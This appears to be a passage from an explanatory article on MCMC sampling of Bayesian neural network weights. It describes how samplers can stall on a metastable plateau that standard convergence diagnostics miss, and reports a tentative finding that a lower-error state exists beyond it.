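| Preconditioned Crank–Nicolson | Mixes the old weights with a fresh draw from the prior, then accepts or rejects | No |
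| NUTS | Follows a path with momentum, then selects a point on it | No |

The agreement makes a step-size error an unlikely explanation. Baglioni and colleagues also repeated the experiment with larger N and P at the same load. The drop became sharper, whereas an effect caused by small networks should have faded.

After the burn-in, the errors fluctuated around a constant value. Much later, they fell to a lower level and stayed there. The averages from before the drop continued the smooth trend from shallower networks and agreed with the theory, so the theory appears to describe a metastable state, meaning one that is stable for a long time but not permanently.

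### How a plateau can pass for equilibrium

For the Langevin, Metropolis-adjusted and Crank–Nicolson samplers, the plateau could last for millions of steps. NUTS left it after a few hundred iterations, but each iteration takes about a thousand small steps.

The usual checks can miss such a plateau because they measure fluctuations around the current state. In a seven-layer example, the blocking estimates levelled off both before and after the drop, so each part of the run looked equilibrated on its own. Comparing chains does not help if all of them enter the same plateau from their random starting weights, because R̂ then stays close to 1 until one of them leaves. The different samplers would also have agreed if all the runs had ended early.

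Suppose a chain has a constant chance of leaving the plateau at each step and stays for three million steps on average. A run of one million steps then has a probability of exp(−1/3), or 72%, of ending before the chain leaves. The probability that this happens in both of two independent runs is 51%. Longer runs help, but in physical systems the lifetime of a metastable state often grows exponentially with system size, so large networks could stay on a plateau for longer than any feasible simulation.

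In a deep network at high load, a successful test may therefore show only that the theory matches samples from a plateau that the chain had not yet left. The lower state may not be the final one either. Baglioni and colleagues saw only downward transitions, which is consistent with the lower state being the true equilibrium, but they describe this identification as tentative.

They know of no mechanism in the literature for the transition. The scalar theory cannot explain it alone, because its equation has only one solution for Q and so describes only one state. The lower state must differ from the plateau in some way the ansatz omits. The kernel's shape might adapt to the labels, as in the adaptive-kernel theories, or the hidden units might organise into the discrete or sparse codes that van Meegen and Sompolinsky describe. The error curves alone do not distinguish between these possibilities.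 It is also unclear whether the sudden drop has the same cause as the gradual drift on Gaussian data, or whether either accounts for the failure that Li and Sompolinsky found beyond about five layers.
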